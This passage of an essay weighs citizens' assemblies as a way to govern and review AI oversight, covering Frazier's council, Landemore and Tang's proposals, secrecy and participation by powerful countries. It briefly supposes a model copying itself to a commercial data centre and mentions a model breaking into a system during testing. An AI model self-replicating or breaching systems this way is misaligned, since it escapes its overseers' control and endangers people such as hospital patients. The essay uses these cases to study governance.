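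When a model does something unexpected in a test, specialists have to read the logs, reproduce the behaviour and find out within hours or days whether it could happen again. A panel of citizens would be slow at this, and sharing the details of how a model broke into a system with them might help someone repeat the attack.

Officials responding to an emergency have no time to convene a citizens' assembly, but an assembly could set limits in advance so that they can act quickly and with public authority. Suppose a model copies itself to a commercial data centre on a Sunday night, and officials can stop it only by cutting off every customer there, including two hospitals. An assembly might have decided a year earlier that officials may disconnect a data centre for up to 48 hours on their own authority, that they must warn hospitals first, and that a judge must approve anything longer.

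Reviewing conduct is closer to what a jury does. The questions would be whether the officials stayed within the limits and whether the company reported the problem when it should have. Specialists would establish the facts, and citizens would judge whether the behaviour was acceptable. The review would also return the process to the people who had set the limits, who might find that 48 hours was too short or that the warning to hospitals had taken too much time.

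Frazier's council fits this division well, since its members choose values and CAISI tests the models. The Citizens' Track covers both values and review, because it would have affected communities help monitor whether governments keep their commitments. Landemore and Tang's assembly needs the most care, because whether a laboratory is keeping to an agreed pace is partly a technical finding, for which citizens depend on inspectors. But an assembly could reasonably judge whether the inspectors had enough access to make that finding, and whether the agreed pace was slow enough.

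### Speed, secrecy and countries that refuse

Critics say that AI moves too fast for deliberation, and that is true of a panel that organisers have to recruit from scratch. A permanent body could respond faster because its members would already be trained and could meet within days. Frazier's plan to recall the council when capabilities change depends on this. Even a permanent body would be too slow for the Sunday night emergency, so the limits have to be set beforehand.

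Citizens' lack of expertise is a smaller obstacle than it looks, as long as they get the right job and enough time. The Cambridge residents came to understand one type of laboratory in four months. But a permanent body loses knowledge when its members leave, as happened when Cambridge's enforcement committee took over from the review board. If half of Frazier's council left each year, instead of all 100 members leaving together, 50 members would always have at least a year's experience.

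Secret information is harder to handle. Companies don't want rivals to learn their methods, and governments don't want attackers to learn about weaknesses, but Tang wants every check on AI to be open and verifiable, according to SayIt. An oversight body could publish which tests it ran, how many a model failed and what the company did next, while withholding instructions for an attack. A few members could take an oath of secrecy and read the rest. The other members and the public would then have to trust those few, which is part of the problem the assembly is meant to solve. This would be especially difficult between the United States and China, since neither would accept the other's assurance that the withheld pages were harmless.

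A lottery makes it hard to influence members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. Once they are chosen, lobbyists have two years to influence them. Shorter terms would protect members better but give them less time to use their training. A ban on gifts and on later jobs in the industry would probably have fewer drawbacks. Since Frazier would have industry experts help write the briefings, opponents of the industry should have an equal part in writing them.

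Landemore's first stage carries a greater risk of capture, because AI companies would own the channel, the data and the models that summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. She suggests that several models from different companies should debate the drafts and record their disagreements, and that people should revise the result in the later stages. These steps would help against the quirks of one model but do less about any bias the models share, and a company could still influence the answers through how its chatbot asks the questions.

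The hardest objection is that powerful countries may refuse to take part. If a global assembly of 100 people allocated seats by population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. It would be difficult to persuade Congress that four Americans are enough on a body that judges American companies. The Chinese government could punish the 17 Chinese members for their votes, so other countries might doubt their independence. Extra seats for the countries that build advanced AI would make the assembly more acceptable to them but less representative of the world's population.

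Landemore doesn't expect governments to be legally bound. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners still cite. If a country refused, she thinks other participants could exclude it from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for computing power and chips. In the stag hunt, a penalty of 2 would lower the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3, which is enough to make cooperation possible again. The threat of exclusion might well work on a middle-sized country, but it is hard to see who could use it against the United States, where Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are based. She also expects such a declaration to gain influence over decades, while several of the companies trying to build advanced AI expect to succeed much sooner.
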